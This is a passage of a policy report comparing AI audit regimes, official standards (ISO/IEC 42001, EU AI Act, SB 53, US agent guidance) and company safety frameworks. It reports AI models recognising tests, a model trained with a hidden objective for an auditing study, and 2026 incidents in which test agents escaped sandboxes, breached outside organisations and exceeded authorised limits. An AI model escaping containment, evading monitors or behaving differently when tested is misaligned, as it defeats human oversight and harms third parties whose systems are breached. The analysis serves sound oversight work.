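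Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where the experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms and several hundred plants, so no plant was essential to an auditor's income. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations have the skills to test them. If an auditor hopes to sell consulting or other services to the same developer later, assigning it at random does little to make it independent. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, because they need time to learn a client's affairs, but a longer assignment also gives the client more time to win them over. Having few developers does help with inspection frequency, because a regulator could examine all of them closely and would not have to guess which ones to visit.

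The largest difference between the Gujarat audits and audits of AI models is in measurement. Gujarat's auditors measured known quantities with instruments, and an auditor who samples smoke properly will get roughly the right answer. The research centre J-PAL notes that auditors and recheckers used the same technology and standard procedures, and that it is rarely possible to observe whether auditors are telling the truth. When an auditor fails to get dangerous help from an AI model, the model may be safe or the auditor may not have tried hard enough.

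A second team could catch an AI auditor who invented results. But if both teams used the same weak test, they would agree and both be wrong. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for running the usual test and give them no reason to look for anything else.

One alternative is to plant a fault and see who finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. Marks and colleagues (2025) similarly trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Such exercises could show which auditors are competent and how much access they need, but only for the kinds of fault that testers think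 to plant.

Surprise inspections are also harder with AI. Plants in Gujarat knew when their regular auditors were coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, so unannounced rechecks were useful. Keeping the date of a test from an AI developer may not be enough, because the model itself may recognise the test. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

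## The record so far of official AI standards

Since 2023, standards bodies and governments have published several AI standards that an auditor could check a developer against. Most prescribe how a company should manage its work, and hardly any contain a test that a model could fail.

### The international standards

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee they set up in 2017. The committee's two standards closest to safety appeared in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, published that February, adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI, but it contains only guidance, so a company cannot pass or fail it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December, sets requirements for an organisation's processes, and auditors can certify an organisation against it.

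ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI, from a hospital with one diagnostic tool to a frontier developer. An organisation that adopts it must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

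Suppose one developer releases a model only if it gives useful help with a weapon in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts, while another accepts one in 100. Both can be certified if each has written down its limit, measured its model against that limit and acted on the result. The auditor checks that the management system works but doesn't test the model, so the certificate doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

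Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. These certificates last three years and require a follow-up visit each year, but frontier developers may release several models between visits. The yearly payment card assessments had the same weakness. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products, so a buyer has to check its scope.

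Commercial certifiers are now competing for this work. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI, Britain's national standards body, already certified companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and added three AI assessments in October 2026. One tests applications built on language models for properties such as correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language. This is useful for checking a customer service chatbot, but these properties have little to do with whether a model can break into computers. Another assesses how a particular product's risks are managed, using ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the US standards institute NIST. Both documents are guidance, so BSI has to decide what counts as passing.

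BSI's third assessment prepares makers of biometric systems for European law. As far as either has announced, neither BSI nor its German competitor DEKRA yet has the official status needed to issue the legal certificate. SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland sell similar services. Their customers generally choose and pay them, as in Gujarat before the experiment.

### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

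The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Providers that follow harmonised standards can be presumed to comply with either set of rules, but the European Commission has so far requested such standards only for high-risk systems. Its request, revised in 2025, covers the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

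CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21. Most of the dates in this timeline come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
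| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025, which they also miss |
| October 2025 | National standards bodies receive prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management |
| May 2026 | They receive prEN 18228, a draft on risk management |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard as EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
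| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The committee missed its deadlines, but European standards usually take longer. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to citation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* gives the average time to develop a European standard as six years. The Commission's first deadline allowed 23 months, less than ISO's average for information technology, and legislators published the final text of the AI Act only nine months before that deadline.

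Unrealistic deadlines still caused problems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, attributes the greater-than-expected burden of compliance to the delayed standards and to slow preparation by national authorities. Legislators had written requirements that depended on technical detail others were to supply, and they gave companies an extra 12 to 16 months when that detail did not arrive.

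The new dates will not change even if the remaining standards are late, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. EN 18286 took nine months to go from draft for comment to adoption, and another three to be cited. If the risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes as long, companies will be able to rely on it from about May 2027, seven months before the first duties begin.

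EN 18286 is a process standard that requires providers of AI systems to maintain a quality management system covering governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a company that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The standard changes rather little for frontier developers, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". Its scope, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces, is mainly providers of high-risk systems, so a frontier developer has a legal reason to use it only if it also sells such a system.

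Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why more specific standards are hard to write. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a laboratory cannot rely on reproducing the developer's result. They propose testing whether the measured property is stable. A laboratory would first fix the software version and the random numbers the model uses, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the score changed.

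Bisconti and Galisai also argue that a general AI standard cannot set a meaningful limit on errors. A miss rate that is acceptable for moderating online comments could be deadly in reading medical scans. They want general standards to define test methods and separate standards for medicine, transport and other sectors to set the limits. This division works less well for frontier models, because help with a biological weapon and loss of control do not belong to any sector, so it isn't clear which committee would set the limits for them. Where nobody knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

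In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average time to develop a standard to four years. It wants clearer deadlines, wider use of technical specifications from other bodies, and clearer rules for issuing its own "common specifications" when a standard is not ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Both aims are reasonable, but giving outsiders time to read and criticise drafts is part of what makes the procedure slow.

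### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Because there were no standards for how to do this, the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice. They began in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, after consulting nearly 1,000 participants. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

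That chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The developer must write a safety framework, as several AI companies had already done, and send it to the Commission's AI Office. It must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before release, it must report its test results and safeguards to the AI Office. In most cases it must also use independent evaluators, but it may choose them and can go without them if it cannot find qualified ones.

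The code is more specific about reporting incidents than about how much risk is acceptable. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But each developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Two signatories could therefore test for the same danger, get similar results, and make opposite decisions about release.

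Even the organisational parts need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of one of the chapter's ten commitments, published 15 months after the code. The commitment requires a company to separate four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and checking independently that the arrangement works. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. According to the analysis, these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It adds a checklist because the code's wording needed clarification.

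The European Parliamentary Research Service explains that only a harmonised standard can give a developer the legal protection of a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool. A developer that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show that it does so by other means.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Even a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined that much would mean an expected penalty of €225 million, far more than the cost of the tests and the lost month in the earlier example of a race. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the model's withdrawal from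 the European market.

The 2026 amendments extended these powers beyond the models. The AI Office is now the main supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions for regulated sectors. It can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. The same law urges the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, without which even large fines would do little to deter violations.

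### Tests and incident guidance in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It groups a company's work on AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement lists 12 risks of generative AI, including help with weapons, and suggests actions for each. Neither document sets a level of risk at which a company should stop developing or deploying a system.

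The government became more interested in testing in 2026. An executive order in June directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a model that crosses a classified threshold would become a "covered frontier model". The government would then ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they first release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing the partners.

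On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Keeping some of this secret has advantages. Developers can't train their models on secret test questions, and a published test of hacking skill might teach people to hack. But outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret test, and developers can't design safeguards to meet a threshold they don't know. The government could publish the method and the threshold while keeping the questions secret.

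Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside would catch an error. It wants federally funded research centres to assess the tests, because restrictions on their outside work keep them financially independent of AI developers. This would copy one part of the Gujarat reform, although the final decision would stay with the agencies.

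NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed American document on 16 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out long tasks) had broken into other organisations' computers. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or evaluate such agents. The NIST unit responsible is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the document also covers systems well short of what most researchers mean by the term.

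National Law Review gives its two new definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has imposed. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. These differ from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which someone attacks a computer system, because the AI system itself is the source of the problem.

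Most of the ten practices are meant to limit the damage from an incident. The company should be able to stop an agent quickly, shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. It should monitor the agent at several levels, from its written reasoning to its network traffic, and make sure the agent cannot alter the logs. The agencies also advise treating the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitoring software. After an incident, the company should preserve the model and its records, warn anyone whose systems the agent reached, and restart only after confirming that the repaired controls work. It could replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

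Some of the preparation is preventive, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. Yet the agencies tell companies to build controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The rule requiring portable pumps at American reactors after Fukushima followed similar reasoning. Mitigation for AI has an extra difficulty, because a developer who carelessly retrains a model after an incident could reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The agencies warn against both, though avoiding them is still partly a research problem.

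The definition of a control incident excludes harm an agent causes on an attacker's instructions. If an attacker plants text on a website that tricks an agent into stealing data, the agencies treat the agent as following instructions, so they do not count the theft as a control incident. This is sensible for studying loss of control, but a company that counted only control incidents would undercount the harm its agents cause.

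The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. But National Law Review predicts that courts will use them as a benchmark for reasonable care, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. These are still only a lawyer's predictions, and even if they came true, the injured person would have to find out what the agent did.

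Doubts about CAISI may also limit the value of its work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings that displease the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

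Some of CAISSI's problems have been reported without anonymous sources. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The car ratings described earlier helped buyers because the testers published every result. A developer may fix a problem after seeing unpublished results, but customers, insurers and rival researchers cannot act on them.

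### California's SB 53 and the states that followed

There is no federal statute, so states have legislated first. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework each year, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers.

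Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer's framework must describe how its practices align with national and international standards. The law does not incorporate any standard by reference. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted only parts of it. If a better standard appears, developers will have to address it without any change in the law, which avoids the problem American agencies have with rules that cite outdated editions of standards. But the requirement has little force until there is a standard that covers dangerous models in precise terms.

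Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours light regulation, praises SB 53 for using existing standards instead of inventing its own. It concedes that AI has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, but sees the law's required disclosures as a way to gather the information needed to develop them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

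The penalties support the critics. SB 53 limits civil fines to $1 million per violation. If a developer could save $10 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework, a single fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt the developer's reputation, so its total losses would be higher, though still small compared with the maximum European fine.

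The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a longer assessment in November 2026, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. It calls the law a critical first step, but finds that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports.

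Both assessments agree, in effect, that the checking is unfinished. The Carnegie review treats this as a matter for implementation, while Americans for Responsible Innovation treats it as a defect in the statute. Readers should know that one of the review's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though this does not make their argument wrong.

Two Californian proposals from 2025 concerned the organisations that check AI systems and developers. Under the original version of AB 1405, firms that audit AI systems would enrol with a state agency and follow common rules, somewhat like accreditation. SB 813 went further and proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would have had a better defence if sued over an injury. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification even if no customer demanded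 it, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The Carnegie review reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If the states' requirements stay similar, a developer can use much the same documents for all of them. If one state requires a serious outside audit, developers that operate nationally may end up doing it, and the other states would benefit without passing a similar requirement.

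### Australia's plan and the Paris call

Australia has announced the most ambitious plan for binding duties. It followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. On 10 November 2026 the government released a review of the incident and promised legislation that it calls the Australian AI Standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six duties for frontier developers operating in the country:

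1. Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks.
3. Allow independent evaluation of models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical advice from Australia's AI Safety Institute and "significant penalties" for violations. The government has not published a draft law. It has yet to define a frontier developer, a serious risk or an independent evaluation, or to specify what "rapidly" means. Despite its name, the plan mostly lists topics for standards that have yet to be written.

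Lawmakers will also have to decide how to treat companies that report their own mistakes. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting how the government can use voluntary reports against the companies that make them, and the incident review suggested exploring a similar limit. The November announcement did not mention such protection. Without it, developers may have the same reason as pathogen laboratories not to look for incidents. Australia is also a small market, so a developer that dislikes the rules might withdraw its models.

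Joint action could make withdrawal less attractive. In November 2026, Canada, France, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as did ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also promised to develop and follow common technical standards.

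The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. BetaKit reports that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments. In the race model, covering only some competitors can add to the danger, but the Paris call is probably too vague to slow its signatories much. Its immediate benefit is small for the same reason. It would matter more if the signatories wrote the promised standards and made them a condition of selling to their governments.

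### Speed, specificity and enforcement

The faster documents came from smaller groups that did not need votes from national bodies. NIST staff were still describing the problem of AI incidents in general terms on 14 May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented what they called a sketch of it in *AI Incident Management*. The ten practices followed five months later, and the European code took about nine months. Governments can therefore produce useful guidance at roughly the speed of AI development if they accept fewer rights for objectors and weaker legal force.

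Official documents are most precise about requirements that don't involve measuring how dangerous a model is, such as reporting deadlines, record-keeping and who is put in charge. No public one sets a general limit on dangerous capability above which a developer may not release a model. The classified American threshold might come closest, but it covers only cyber skills, and crossing it leads to a request for early access, not a ban. Developers usually have to set a release limit in their own frameworks.

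Enforcement is strongest in the European Union, where the law lets the Commission impose fines large enough to matter to a large developer, though it has had this power for only a few months. California can impose only light penalties on a developer that breaks its own promises. The American federal guidance and the Paris call have no penalties of their own.

Apparently no one has yet studied whether any of these documents has reduced harm. Most are too new for researchers to compare the years before and after. ISO/IEC 42001 is old enough that researchers could begin to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, as they did for the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001. The results would apply more to ordinary companies that use AI than to frontier developers, which are too few for statistical comparison.

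Frontier developers must now report incidents in Europe and California, and these reports could become the first consistent record of what goes wrong. The number of reported incidents will probably rise at first even if safety improves, because companies will be looking harder and more people will be using agents. Counting incidents per million hours of agent use would help adjust for the growth in use, if regulators agreed on what to count and developers disclosed the hours.

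## The record so far of standards written by AI companies and other private bodies

AI companies began writing their own safety rules before any official standard for frontier models existed, and the official documents now rely on those rules. The European code of practice and California's SB 53 both require developers to have a safety framework but largely let them decide what goes into it. The framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards it applies in response.

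### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and dates the first ones to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later. METR counted twelve published frameworks.

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known biological weapon. The company then tests whether its model can do this. It might give people with basic laboratory training a planning exercise and let half of them use the model. If that half does much better, the company has to add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft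 of the model.

The wording of the threshold matters as much as the test. For example, 3 of 20 novices might complete the exercise without the model and 6 of 20 with it. If the threshold is "significant" help, one company could conclude that the model meets it because the success rate doubled, while another could conclude that it doesn't because a difference of three people might be chance. Both could claim to have followed their frameworks.

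The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards. Unlike a standards body, a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. This lets it keep up with its own technology far better than an ISO committee could, but also lets it lower a requirement that has become inconvenient.

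### One risk in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it could help expert teams make new weapons capable of far more damage.

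OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two similar levels. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond that of the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment. The test in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is whether a model would let an attacker with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm.

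The companies differ more in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. Google DeepMind's staff must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. Anthropic used to tie each threshold to a fixed set of security and release measures. Since February 2026, it has separated the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry.

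All three companies had models near the lower threshold in 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached it, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definite proof, and Google DeepMind reported an early warning for a version of Gemini 2.5. Each company responded with extra precautions. These decisions are some of the best evidence that frameworks affect what companies do, because the companies accepted the burden of these precautions before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. They might have added some of the same protections without a framework, since being publicly linked to a weapon would be very bad for business.

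### How the companies score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores counted only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would have scored zero, just like one that had done nothing.

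Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the text of twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the companies could have scored much higher by copying each other. Hardly any companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate.

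The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most recent grades. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1. The top three received a B-, a C+ and a C for their safety frameworks. Four of the nine had not published a full framework.

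The reviewers wanted measurable thresholds and clearer authority. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. These criticisms of how the companies are organised are useful, but the grades are judgements. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The institute also campaigns on AI risk and has called for pauses in development.

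None of these scores measures whether a company kept the commitments in its own framework. To find out, someone would have to check each clause against the company's internal records.

### The pause pledge

In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this promise in the third version, from February 2026, and no longer has to stop if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

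Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The race model somewhat supports this argument if two rivals are close behind. Anthropic kept other duties, and the Future of Life Institute says its framework is comparatively detailed and includes commitments to third-party audits.

The institute's reviewers nevertheless called the change a "moving goalpost". They said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. They wanted Anthropic to restore its pledge.

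Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so Anthropic's pledge, which made no exception for rivals, was either a mistake when it was made or a real sacrifice. Other companies and legislators may have relied on it. In terms of the compliance inequality, the expected penalty for dropping the pledge was mostly reputational damage, while the burden of keeping it grew as rivals came closer. Legislation would have made little difference. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

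In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The companies had not defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

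A company's offer to pause if its rivals do still has some value, because the leader would keep its lead if every company paused. But a company can also make the offer safely when it expects the condition never to be met. An offer would be more credible if it named the test result that would trigger a pause and who would check that rivals had stopped.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

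Safety frameworks had focused mainly on release. In these incidents the harm came earlier, while the companies were running tests meant to make release safe. The Future of Life Institute had just recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before employees used it widely. A developer that carefully evaluated every model before selling it could have followed most of its own rules and still caused such an incident.

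OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company acted partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

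On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's new safeguards, says that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the agent kept working for hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Reuters reported that month that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

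The pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no leading developer would ever stop alone. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in about two months without an order from a regulator. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. They also came after public embarrassment, when continuing could have driven away customers and led to legislation, so a firm that cared only about money might have done the same. The shelved release is somewhat stronger evidence, because the company gave up a product over a failure that its own tests had found.

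The promised rewrite of the framework has been slower. OpenAI's list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November 2026 includes no new edition. On 18 November the company published an account of how it protects models in research, in internal use and after release. It now runs training without an internet connection and says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These commitments are much more concrete than most in the frameworks, and an auditor could test the 35-second claim.

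### Attempts at a common standard

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised better tests and a public library of solutions that could support industry standards. The Forum says its job is to identify good practice, support research and share information. It lets engineers at rival companies compare methods, but it does not license or punish its members.

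In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the US government. It would be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which polices American brokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the big AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

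Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that the three companies now wanted to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of late November 2026, none of the companies appears to have announced a launch.

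The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would also spell out how companies should carry out the promises they have already made. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report on The Information's story, the planners had not agreed whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's own testing centre. Some doubted that the government centre had the resources to do all the testing.

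According to 李, White House officials drafted an executive order to create a joint body, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The government then dropped out, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

Zuckerberg objects that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without a public or private body governing the industry. Huang calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Their position has some merit where a fault mainly hurts the company's customers, who can sue or leave, but much less where a model helps someone attack a third party. A strict rule that covered every company would also protect Meta from rivals that cut corners on safety.

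The planned authority might not do either. Its founders expect to leave Meta and many developers of openly downloadable models out of the first round of evaluations, though its standards could later cover models that reach the relevant level of capability. Some people in the industry fear the opposite problem, that three large companies would write rules that smaller competitors, especially those with open models, could not afford to follow. Both problems depend on the membership rules, which the planners had not settled. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry by creating a new institution.

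The authority as reported is weaker than FINRA, since it has neither compulsory membership nor a government regulator above it. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Even INPO, the nuclear operators' body, needed a regulator behind it. A new authority could begin by publishing tests and accrediting auditors, which would be useful even without penalties, but it would be unlikely to restrain a member that thought a rival was about to overtake it.

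### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the chief rivals did sign one document together. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertakes to do four things:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, with internal controls for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
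2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

Meta's signature is less surprising given that the accord begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal commentary, points out that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, so a company could hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow test to run and still keep its promise.

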